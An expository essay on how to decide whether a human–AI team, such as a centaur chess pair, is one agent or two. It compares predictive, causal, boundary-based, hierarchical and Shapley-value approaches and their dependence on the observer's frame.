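When a human and a robot share a goal, the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues call this result incorrect and explain that the example breaks one of the algorithm's assumptions. They hope a later version will be able to tell the two apart.

This failure matters for centaurs because their partners are supposed to share a goal. The algorithm would probably merge Cramton and Stephen into one agent even without their engines, although the two men sometimes argued about what to play.

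### Which description predicts the moves?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that doesn't require changing the rules. His "intentional stance" treats a system as if it had beliefs and desires whenever this helps to predict its behaviour. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are more useful. A thermostat is a borderline case, because saying "it wants the room at 20 degrees" is about as simple as describing its switch.

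Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. A "device" description gives the system's response to each input, and an "agent" description gives a goal and assumes that the system pursues it fairly well. Let *D* and *G* be the probabilities that the device and agent descriptions gave to the behaviour that somebody observed. If both descriptions seemed equally likely beforehand, then:

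*P*(agent) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid containing four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles, the device description was better by about 270 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent description was better by more than 900 to one. The triangle still counted as an agent even when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away.

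In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. It looked like a device if the agent description assumed a fixed goal, but very much like an agent if the description allowed the goal to change. Similarly, if a programmer redirects her coding agent halfway through a job, an observer who assumes that the pair has one fixed goal might not recognise any goal at all.

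A fixed chess engine should do well on this test, although it fails the causal one. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a neural network from the Go program AlphaGo. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. Kenton and colleagues object that this method uses only what a system actually does, so it could count the rock in the pipe as an agent. The causal test avoids this problem, but someone has to run experiments or at least know how they would turn out, whereas the predictive test can be applied to the record of a game from 2005.

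Orseau and colleagues compared agents with devices, but a similar calculation can compare a model of a team as one agent with a model of it as two partners. Suppose ZackS plays 40 moves. One observer treats ZackS as a single strong player who wants to win, and gives each move played a 60 per cent chance. Another observer models the partners separately, giving 90 per cent to the engine's first choice and 5 per cent to whatever the humans play when they overrule it. If the humans overrule the engine four times, the second observer gives the full sequence of moves about 100 times the probability that the first does, but if they overrule it eight times, the first observer's probability is about 1,000 times higher.

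On these invented figures, a pair looks more like a single player when its human intervenes often. But this may only be because the second observer has a poor model of the humans. Someone who knew Cramton and Stephen well might predict when they would overrule the engine, and modelling the partners separately would then work better again.

Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on what the observer knows. ZackS's opponents saw only the moves, so they had little choice but to treat ZackS as one strong player. A spectator running the same engines could have predicted many of its moves from the engines' recommendations.

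MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the choice between agent and device with a score. It measures how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than random guessing does. A mouse that chooses between two directions and heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores:

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. The score also falls when a goal is easy to reach, because success is then weaker evidence of trying. Beating beginners would therefore be weaker evidence of a centaur's aims than beating grandmasters.

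The tester still has to choose which goals to consider. MacDermott and colleagues note that any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes. To get a useful result, the tester has to measure how well the engine's moves serve some outcome beyond the moves themselves, such as winning.

Some researchers doubt that there is a sharp line between agents and non-agents. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) argues that a theory of agency should cover thermostats, which behave in some ways as if they were agents, even if they lack something that real agents have. Its companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), adds that we can usually interpret the same system as an agent in many ways, and questions whether we can separate the two groups even in principle.

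### Where does the agent end?

Before we can test whether a human–AI pair is an agent, we have to decide what belongs to the pair. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde included this question in their 2009 definition of minimal agency. According to *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023), they require an agent to define its own individuality, be an active source of activity in its environment, and regulate that activity according to norms. A bacterium meets all three conditions because it makes its own membrane, swims towards food, and does well or badly depending on whether it stays alive.

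Fritz 8 does much worse, because its programmers decided where the program ends and what counts as a good move, and it does nothing until somebody gives it a position. Cramton and Stephen pass easily. ZackS as a whole had a boundary and a norm, but the two men supplied both when they chose which computers to use and entered a tournament they wanted to win. If an agent has to create its own boundary, the men are agents and the team probably isn't.

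Other definitions are far more generous or far stricter. By the minimal definition in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, two electrons count as an agent. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, instead measure agency by how much a system's choices matter to its own continued existence:

*A* = |∂*J*/∂*π*|

Here *π* is the system's policy, and *J* is its expected distance from breaking down over some period. An engine has little agency by this measure, because people can copy, pause or restart it whatever moves it plays. But a human chess player doesn't have much either during a game, since losing rarely threatens their life. The measure seems better suited to comparing organisms with robots than to deciding who played a move.

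Solé and colleagues also sort human–AI pairs into three broad classes. In "instrumental" pairs, the AI is a tool. In "co-operative" pairs, such as a person working with a language model, each partner could act separately. In "integrated" pairs, perception and decisions are spread across both partners. Solé and colleagues think integrated pairs could be the most powerful but also the most fragile, because such a close exchange may amplify a person's errors instead of correcting them if the person loses control of it.

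A Markov blanket is a statistical way to draw the boundary. It is a set of variables *B* that separates what is inside a system, *I*, from what is outside it, *O*:

*P*(*I*, *O* | *B*) = *P*(*I* | *B*) × *P*(*O* | *B*)

Once we know the state of the blanket, we can't learn any more about the outside by studying the inside. For a team playing online, the blanket might consist of the moves it sends and receives and the time on the clocks, which would put the humans and their computers together on the inside.

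Even this boundary doesn't fully separate the two teams, though. If both run Fritz 8, we can learn something about one team's screen by looking at the other's, even after we know all the moves. We would have to add the choice of engine to the blanket, and perhaps the opening books that both teams had read.

We can also draw more than one blanket around parts of the same game. One could surround Fritz 8, with a surface made up of the positions people enter and the moves it displays. Another could surround Cramton, and a third both teams and the server. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) accepts that blankets can contain other blankets, extend to tools and shift as people change their technology. It suggests using them to map how the boundaries between people and computers move. Such a map could be useful to a designer, but it doesn't tell us which of the nested systems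 is the agent.

Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues raised the deeper objection that Markov blankets began as a tool for working with statistical models, and that a boundary in a model needn't be a boundary in the world. *The empire strikes back* (2021) summarises this objection and replies that both uses of blankets, in models and in the world, rest on the same mathematics, and that researchers can treat blankets as useful descriptions without claiming more. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) takes a middle position. A model of a living thing may need extra features, such as the processes by which the organism produces itself, but the blanket can still describe the part of the model that concerns boundaries.

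*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) describes a method in which researchers either specify the boundary or let a program infer it from data. The inferred boundary still depends on which variables the researchers recorded. If they recorded only the moves, the program couldn't find a boundary between Cramton and Stephen.

### Agents that consist of agents

Perhaps we don't have to choose between the nested systems. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit observes that many agents consist of other agents, as a corporation consists of departments. He calls the larger agent a superagent and its members subagents. As a rough test, he asks whether the intentional stance is useful at both levels. It usually is for a corporation and its employees, but a crowd in a shopping centre is probably easier to predict as separate people.

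Kulveit admits that he has no satisfactory account of what makes something a real superagent, and argues that researchers need a mathematical theory of superagents. The theory should describe superagents and their members as the same kind of mathematical object, so that a superagent can itself be part of a larger one. It should also cover conflicts between a superagent and its members, including cases where the superagent gains agency at their expense. The automated warehouse might be such a case, if the company meets its targets more reliably because the pickers no longer decide how fast to work.

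The superagent needn't be more powerful than its members. Kulveit's example is a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which has some agency but less than the students in it. A centaur could also have only weak agency of its own, which would explain little about its behavior that the human's wants don't already explain.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, offer a theory that meets at least the first of Kulveit's requirements. They developed it to study competing tendencies inside AI models. Each agent is a probability distribution that gives high probability to the outcomes it favours, and so is each group of agents. With two members and equal weights, the group's distribution is:

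*P*(*o*) ∝ √(*P*₁(*o*) × *P*₂(*o*))

Each member uses log *P*ᵢ to measure how good an outcome is. It benefits from joining if the expected value of log *P*ᵢ is higher under the group's distribution than if it acted alone. Lee and colleagues proved that two members with different distributions can't both benefit if there are only two possible outcomes, but sometimes can if there are three or more.

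Chess has three possible outcomes. Suppose both partners give 90 per cent to a win, but one gives 7 per cent to a draw and 3 per cent to a loss, while the other hates draws and gives 3 per cent to a draw and 7 per cent to a loss. The group then gives about 90.8 per cent to a win and 4.6 per cent to each of the other outcomes, and both partners are slightly better off by their own standards.

This works because the group blends its members' preferences. Lee and colleagues also proved that the members can't all benefit if the group follows one of them at random each time. A human who picks either her own move or the engine's falls between these two cases, since she follows one partner at a time but doesn't choose at random. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether an ordinary chess centaur is a superagent.

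A commenter on Kulveit's post proposed a simpler test: a choice shows intent if it would be the single best choice for some belief and some goal. The same test applies to a group's combined choice, so two people can each act with intent while the pair does not. For example, each might toss a coin to outguess the other, but no shared goal would make a pair of coin tosses the single best plan.

### Who contributed most?

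None of these tests measures how much each partner contributed. Suppose a human alone scores 0.10 points per game against some opponent, the engine alone scores 0.80, and the two together score 0.85. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, credits each partner with the average amount they add across all the orders in which the partners could join.

| Order of joining | Human adds | Engine adds |
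|---|---|---|
| Human first | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Engine first | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.075 | 0.775 |

The engine gets credit for about 91 per cent of the score. But the human may have entered the tournament, chosen the opening and decided to play for a win, and only the human would notice a new stalemate rule. A partner can therefore contribute little to the score and still be the clearest agent in the team. A fast processor might also add a great deal to the score without being an agent at all.

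The shares also depend on what "alone" means. The engine scores 0.80 alone only if somebody has entered it in the tournament and connected it to the server. If the human is the only person who would do this, the engine alone scores 0, and the shares become 0.475 for the human and 0.375 for the engine. If we instead keep the original scores but add the programmers as a third contributor, without whom the engine would score 0, the engine and the programmers get about 0.383 each and the human gets about 0.083.

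Ferreira argues that whether a machine acts for somebody else depends on whether a person holds a mandate over it, not on where its goal came from. He classes a coding agent working for a developer as delegated, and a program that learns a game by playing against itself as autonomous, even though people gave it the game.

### Does the choice of frame make the question empty?

Abel and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a frame. The frame fixes the system's boundary, which variables could be causes, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting. They think each of these choices is arbitrary. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal.

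*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines an agent as existing only within a "layer", a description of the world at a chosen scale. The agent's available actions must also affect what happens outside it. ZackS might be an agent in a description of tournament results but not in a description of who pressed which key.

A question can have correct answers even when they depend on a frame. A passenger walking forward through a train may be moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the carriage and 205 relative to the track, and both figures are correct. Physicists have a formula for converting one speed into the other. But Abel and colleagues say they don't yet have a mathematical definition of a frame for agency, so there is no comparable way to convert "the pair is the agent" into "the human is the agent".

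Calling the choice of frame "arbitrary" may also be too strong. Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that matter to the question and that somebody could clearly measure and change, which rules out many strange frames. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that researchers might prefer frames that predict or explain more. Cramton would count as an agent in almost any sensible frame and the rock in very few, while whether Fritz 8 and ZackS count depends much more on the frame.

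In practice, people can often choose a frame by asking what they need to know. The organisers who change the stalemate rule want the players to adapt before the next round, so they should use a timescale of hours and write to the humans. The online shop could run a version of the causal test on the agent that erased the product reviews. It would restore the old code, add a note that new customers rely on the reviews, and repeat the job several times. If the agent keeps the reviews, its choice responds to information about the consequences, and the shop can prevent similar mistakes by providing more of it. If the agent still erases them, the shop will need a firm rule or a different agent.
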